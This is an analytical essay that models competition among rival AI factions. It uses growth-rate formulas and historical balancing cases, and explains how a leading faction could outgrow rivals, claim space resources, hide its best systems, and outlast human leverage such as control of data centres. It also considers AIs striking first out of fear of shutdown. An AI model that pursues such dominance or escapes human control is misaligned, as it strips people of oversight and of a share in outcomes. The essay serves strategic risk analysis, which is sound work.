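Let *s* be the leader's share of total strength and *q* the efficiency with which the others pool theirs. At a *q* of 1, they act as one faction. At 0.5, they lose half their strength to mistrust, duplicated work and incompatible systems. They can match the leader as long as *q* × (1 − *s*) is at least *s*, which means

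*s* ≤ *q*/(1 + *q*)

If the leader's growth rate exceeds theirs by *d* a year, the ratio of its strength to their combined strength rises as exp(*d* × *t*). The time left before it reaches the threshold is

ln(*q* × (1 − *s*)/*s*)/*d*

A leader that starts with 30 per cent leaves the others this much time:

| Pooling efficiency, *q* | Threshold | Time left if *d* is 0.15 | Time left if *d* is 1.5 |
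|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.6 years | 7 months |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3.7 years | 4.5 months |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 year | 5 weeks |

Three equal factions start with a third of the total strength each, so any two can beat the third only if *q*, the fraction of their combined strength that two allies can use, is above 0.5. If *q* were 0.6, A would match B and C together after 29 months, rather than the 110 months it would take if *q* were 1, even though A doubles every 10 months and they double every 11.

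### Do weaker powers combine in time?

McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, distinguishes internal balancing, in which states build up their own capabilities, from external balancing, in which they form alliances. For B and C, an alliance raises *q*, while a build-up lowers A's growth advantage. At full pooling, cutting that advantage from 0.15 to 0.1 would give them 8.5 years instead of 5.6.

Whether they would do either is less certain. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that over the past five centuries, states often combined against the strongest power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. When power in the global system was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson point out that sea powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted other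 great powers' territory. An AI faction that grew by selling useful services would resemble a sea power in this respect, and its rivals might feel little need to oppose it until it was too large to balance.

The United States after the Cold War is a more recent example. Layne describes a seemingly ironclad rule that dominant powers always provoke the others into combining against them. Some scholars replied that American power was too great to balance, and benevolent enough that no one needed to. *World Out of Balance* (2011), the introduction to a set of journal articles on this dispute, notes that the European Union, China and other powers together had more than enough economic strength to balance the United States but never formed an alliance. A leader with a quarter of the total is too large for the others to balance only if *q* is below a third, so the others were either very bad at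 pooling their strength or did not want to.

Balancing has also failed against a much more dangerous leader. In ancient China, six states repeatedly allied against Qin, but Qin made separate bargains with them and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. A could use the same strategy against B and C. Each of them would also prefer to leave the work of opposing A to the other, though this temptation is weaker with two rivals than with fifty, because neither can expect the other to succeed alone.

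### Time to notice, agree and act

Suppose the others need two and a half years to notice that the leader is pulling away, agree on a response and carry it out. A leader that starts with a 30 per cent share would have 38 per cent by the end of that period if its growth advantage were 0.15, and 95 per cent if it were 1.5. If the others relied on quarterly figures for chip purchases, they would see 22 sets before the leader matched their combined share in the slow case, and only two in the fast one.

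AI factions could negotiate much faster than governments. If they did everything ten times as fast, the leader would again have only 38 per cent when they finished. But B and C might still need months to build data centres or weapons, and any human allies would need time to understand what was happening. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the superpowers took a long time to develop the ideas and diplomacy that kept the Cold War fairly stable. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

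B and C may also find it hard to tell how strong A is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win a war. A could also hide its best systems. B and C would then have to either act on weak evidence or wait for clear evidence, by which time their combined strength would no longer be enough to balance A.

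### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson argues for Forethought that a large economy could outgrow smaller ones, and the first of several objections he considers is trade. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the other countries traded freely among themselves, their bloc would be larger and would outgrow it. Taking initial world output as 100 and setting *e* to 1 in the growth law, the United States would never pass 37.5, however large the bloc became. If the others were instead five separate economies of 15 that did not trade with one another, none of them would pass 37.5, while the United States kept growing.

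A leader facing a united bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country that led in AI could plausibly reach that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce that much. A smaller share could be enough if the leader's rivals trade poorly with one another.

His next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. If a leader with 60 per cent of total output stopped trading and every country's output fell to a third, the leader would still have 60 per cent of the total and could go on to outgrow the rest. It might avoid a sudden stop by using the threat to win a trade deal that preserved its advantage, or by withdrawing gradually. But the leader keeps the same share only if all countries lose about the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' fell only by half, 60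 and 40 would both become 20. An AI faction that had plenty of software but bought its chips and electricity from others would lose far more than they would.

Davidson also asks whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each control 1 per cent of output, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Majorities of 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2 could follow, leaving only two of the original hundred. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

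He gives four reasons why people might join anyway:

- They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology could hold the bloc together.
- AI might make it possible to promise credibly never to split.
- The leader might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from breaking away.

He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. The point about ideology offers B little reassurance, because A and B have different goals. If B helped A outgrow C, B would then face A alone and could not restore the balance if A grew even slightly faster. A would be more like the single country, as long as its copies stayed loyal to one goal.

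Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make such an effort against authoritarian countries, but he is unsure whether even they would pass 90 per cent of world output.

### Taking what nobody owns

Davidson's second argument is that a leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns before technology reached its limits and followers caught up. The largest of these resources are in space, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. *How to make the future better* makes the same point about a single country or company with a temporary lead in technology.

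If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, a leader with 60 per cent of output would get 60 per cent of space, and the others could no longer reduce its share by copying its technology. Its share would rise only if the race for space favoured whoever was already ahead. Davidson is uncertain whether it would. The others might foresee the danger and insist on their share, or the leader might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty.

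A head start could be enough if the machines that claim these resources also build copies of themselves. Suppose the machines double every month, and the leader starts three months early with 1.5 times as many as the others combined will start with. When the others start, the leader has 12 times as many machines as they do, and if both sides keep expanding until every resource is claimed, it ends up with 92 per cent of them. Matching the leader's technology after that would not help a follower claim more.

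One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on settling space, was unsure whether settling the solar system would favour the first to arrive. JordanStone, a researcher on space and AI, replied that it might.

Spain and Portugal's division of unclaimed territory in the New World, under the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, did not last. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, both wanted to keep other powers out, but Britain, France and the Netherlands later surpassed them in economic and military strength. Spain and Portugal had claimed far more land than they could occupy. A faction that was already using most of the Sun's energy, rather than only claiming it, would be much harder to overtake.

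### What size does not settle

A small power can sometimes protect itself by threatening damage that a larger one will not accept. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, gives the example of North Korea. Its population is 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that even enormous economic growth would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. To gain that advantage, the country would have to destroy all the rival's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, since a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand.

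B could deter A in the same way if it could destroy something A needed, such as chip factories or power stations, even after A had struck first. Fast growth would weaken the threat. A faction that lost 90 per cent of its machinery would need 3.3 doublings to replace it, which would take just over three years if machinery doubled yearly, or just over three months if it doubled monthly. A would still have reason to worry if C was ready to take advantage of its weakness.

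Deterrence stops attacks but does little to stop growth. B might be perfectly safe from A and still unable to keep A from taking the rest of the solar system. B's weapons would also help humans only if B was willing to use them on humans' behalf.

The balance between attack and defence changes the threshold as well. Suppose an attacker needs *m* times the defender's strength to win, and the others pool their strength perfectly. The leader can then defeat them once its share reaches *m*/(1 + *m*), and they can defeat the leader until its share passes 1/(1 + *m*):

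| Strength an attacker needs | Leader can defeat the others from | Others can defeat the leader up to |
|---|---|---|
| Half the defender's | 33% | 67% |
| Equal to the defender's | 50% | 50% |
| Three times the defender's | 75% | 25% |

When defence is easy, B and C are safe until A has three quarters of the total, but they can no longer stop A's growth by force once it passes one quarter. When attack is easy, whichever side strikes first wins over a wide range of shares, including the equal thirds the three factions began with. Experts disagree about whether AI would make defence or attack easy. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that it could help attackers invent biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines, and Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. They add that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

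### Would the others strike early?

B and C might attack while they are still the stronger side. Suppose A has 45 per cent of the total now and will have 60 per cent in a year, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share, and a war destroys a fifth of everything. If B and C fight now, they can expect 44 per cent of the total (55 per cent of the remaining 80). If they wait a year, they can expect only 32 per cent from fighting, so A won't need to offer them more than that. So they do better to fight now, unless A can guarantee them at least 44 per cent later. A would gain from giving that guarantee, because it can expect only 36 per cent from a war now but would keep 56 per cent under peace on these terms.

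Such a guarantee is hard to make believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial once a country has become overwhelmingly powerful, and that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. They are more hopeful about what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack very difficult or impossible. They also think modest reassurance might be enough if rivals doubted that the leader would ever gain a decisive advantage.

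Both obstacles apply to A, whose successors may have different goals. A might reassure B by letting B shut down some of A's chips, but A could later build chips that B did not control.

States have fought preventive wars out of fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and *Against racing to AGI* predicts that countries at risk of falling behind would consider sabotage and military strikes. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think war would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Brundage lists a massive gap in economic growth rates among the changes that could provoke an attack.

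*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent someone else's. If this holds for AI factions, B and C have to fear an attack soon after A pulls ahead, when A is strong enough to stop them from catching up but not yet large enough to ignore them.

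The weaker side can also try to make an early attack unnecessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI industry resilient enough that it need not race or panic when a rival advances. B and C could spread their copies and power supplies over many sites. This would help them survive a temporary lead, but if the lead kept widening, it would only give them more time.

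### When does human help count?

Suppose that people side with B and C, and that everyone on that side pools their strength perfectly. Human help changes the outcome only if A is stronger than B and C but weaker than B, C and the humans together. In other words, the human share has to be at least as large as the gap between A's share and its rivals' combined share. If A grows faster than everyone else, that period can be very short:

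| Human share when A draws level with B and C | Period in which human help decides, if *d* is 0.15 | If *d* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 months | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 7 weeks | 5 days |

The human share would probably fall as the factions grew, even if the factions stayed equal to one another. If people's resources stayed the same while all three factions doubled theirs every year, a human share of 10 per cent would shrink to 1.4 per cent in three years.

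People could matter more than their share suggests if they controlled things that A depended on. Suppose A has 55 per cent, B and C have 44 between them, and humans have 1. If human companies own the data centres that provide a fifth of A's strength, the companies can bring A level with B and C combined by shutting those data centres down. Handing half of that capacity to B and C would also make the two sides equal. This influence lasts only until A has data centres and power stations of its own.

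Using it could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation where humans fear that an AI will gain the advantage and the AI expects them to shut it down, so each has a reason to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. People might also take different sides, since an AI could offer its code and engineering advice to governments with little to lose, in return for their help.

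B and C could avoid many of the problems of an alliance by merging into one faction with a compromise goal. If A has 40 per cent and B and C have 30 each, an alliance with a *q* of 0.5 has an effective strength of 30 and loses, while a merged faction could have close to 60. But B and C would have to build a successor that both trusted to keep the compromise, and A could try to prevent the merger by offering one of them better terms.

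A deal among all three factions is easiest to reach before anyone knows which will pull ahead. Three equal factions could agree that the winner would leave 15 per cent of everything to each of the others and 5 per cent to humans. Each would give up part of what it might win in return for a guarantee against losing everything. Once A was clearly ahead, it would have little reason to sign. Even an early agreement would need a way to bind the winner. Humans would have the best chance of being included while the factions still depended on human data centres and power supplies.
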